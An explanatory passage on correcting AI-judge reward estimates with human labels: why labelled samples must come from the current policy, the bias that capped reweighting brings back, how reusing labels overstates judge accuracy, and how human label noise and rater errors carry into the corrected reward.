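The human-labelled sample must include outputs from the current policy. Optimisation can make rare outputs common, and a correction measured before training may not cover them. If one output in 1,000 triggers an error, a random sample of 500 will miss the error about 60% of the time. Reweighting can't correct a missed error, because it only changes how much the labelled outputs count.

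Even when the answer is present, a few human labels may have to represent a large share of the policy's new outputs. Xia and colleagues recompute the weights during IPO training and cap them so that no single label dominates. Their proofs assume no cap, and capping the weights reintroduces some of the judge's bias. Collecting new human labels on the trained policy's outputs is safer. At Lambert's prices, each round of 500 labels costs from about $500 to more than $5,000.

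Developers also need to use separate human labels for choosing a judge and for measuring its accuracy. If they try ten judges and keep the one that agrees best with the 500 human labels, those labels will overstate that judge's accuracy. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on a different sample.

All of these methods treat the human label as correct, so if people favour long answers, the corrected reward will too. Random mistakes also distort the result. If people mislabel 10% of pairs at random, a true win rate of 60% looks like 58%. Feng and colleagues warn that their certificates carry over any bias in the human annotations, and that tasks on which people disagree, such as safety, need a method that doesn't treat a single label as the truth.

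Correcting a scorer with human labels can do harm when people cannot judge the answers. Suppose people compare two summaries of a long technical report they haven't read, and prefer the more fluent one, which contains a serious error. A scorer with access to the report picks the other summary. The correction treats the scorer's choice as bias and trains the policy away from that summary. More human labels of the same kind would make this result more certain.
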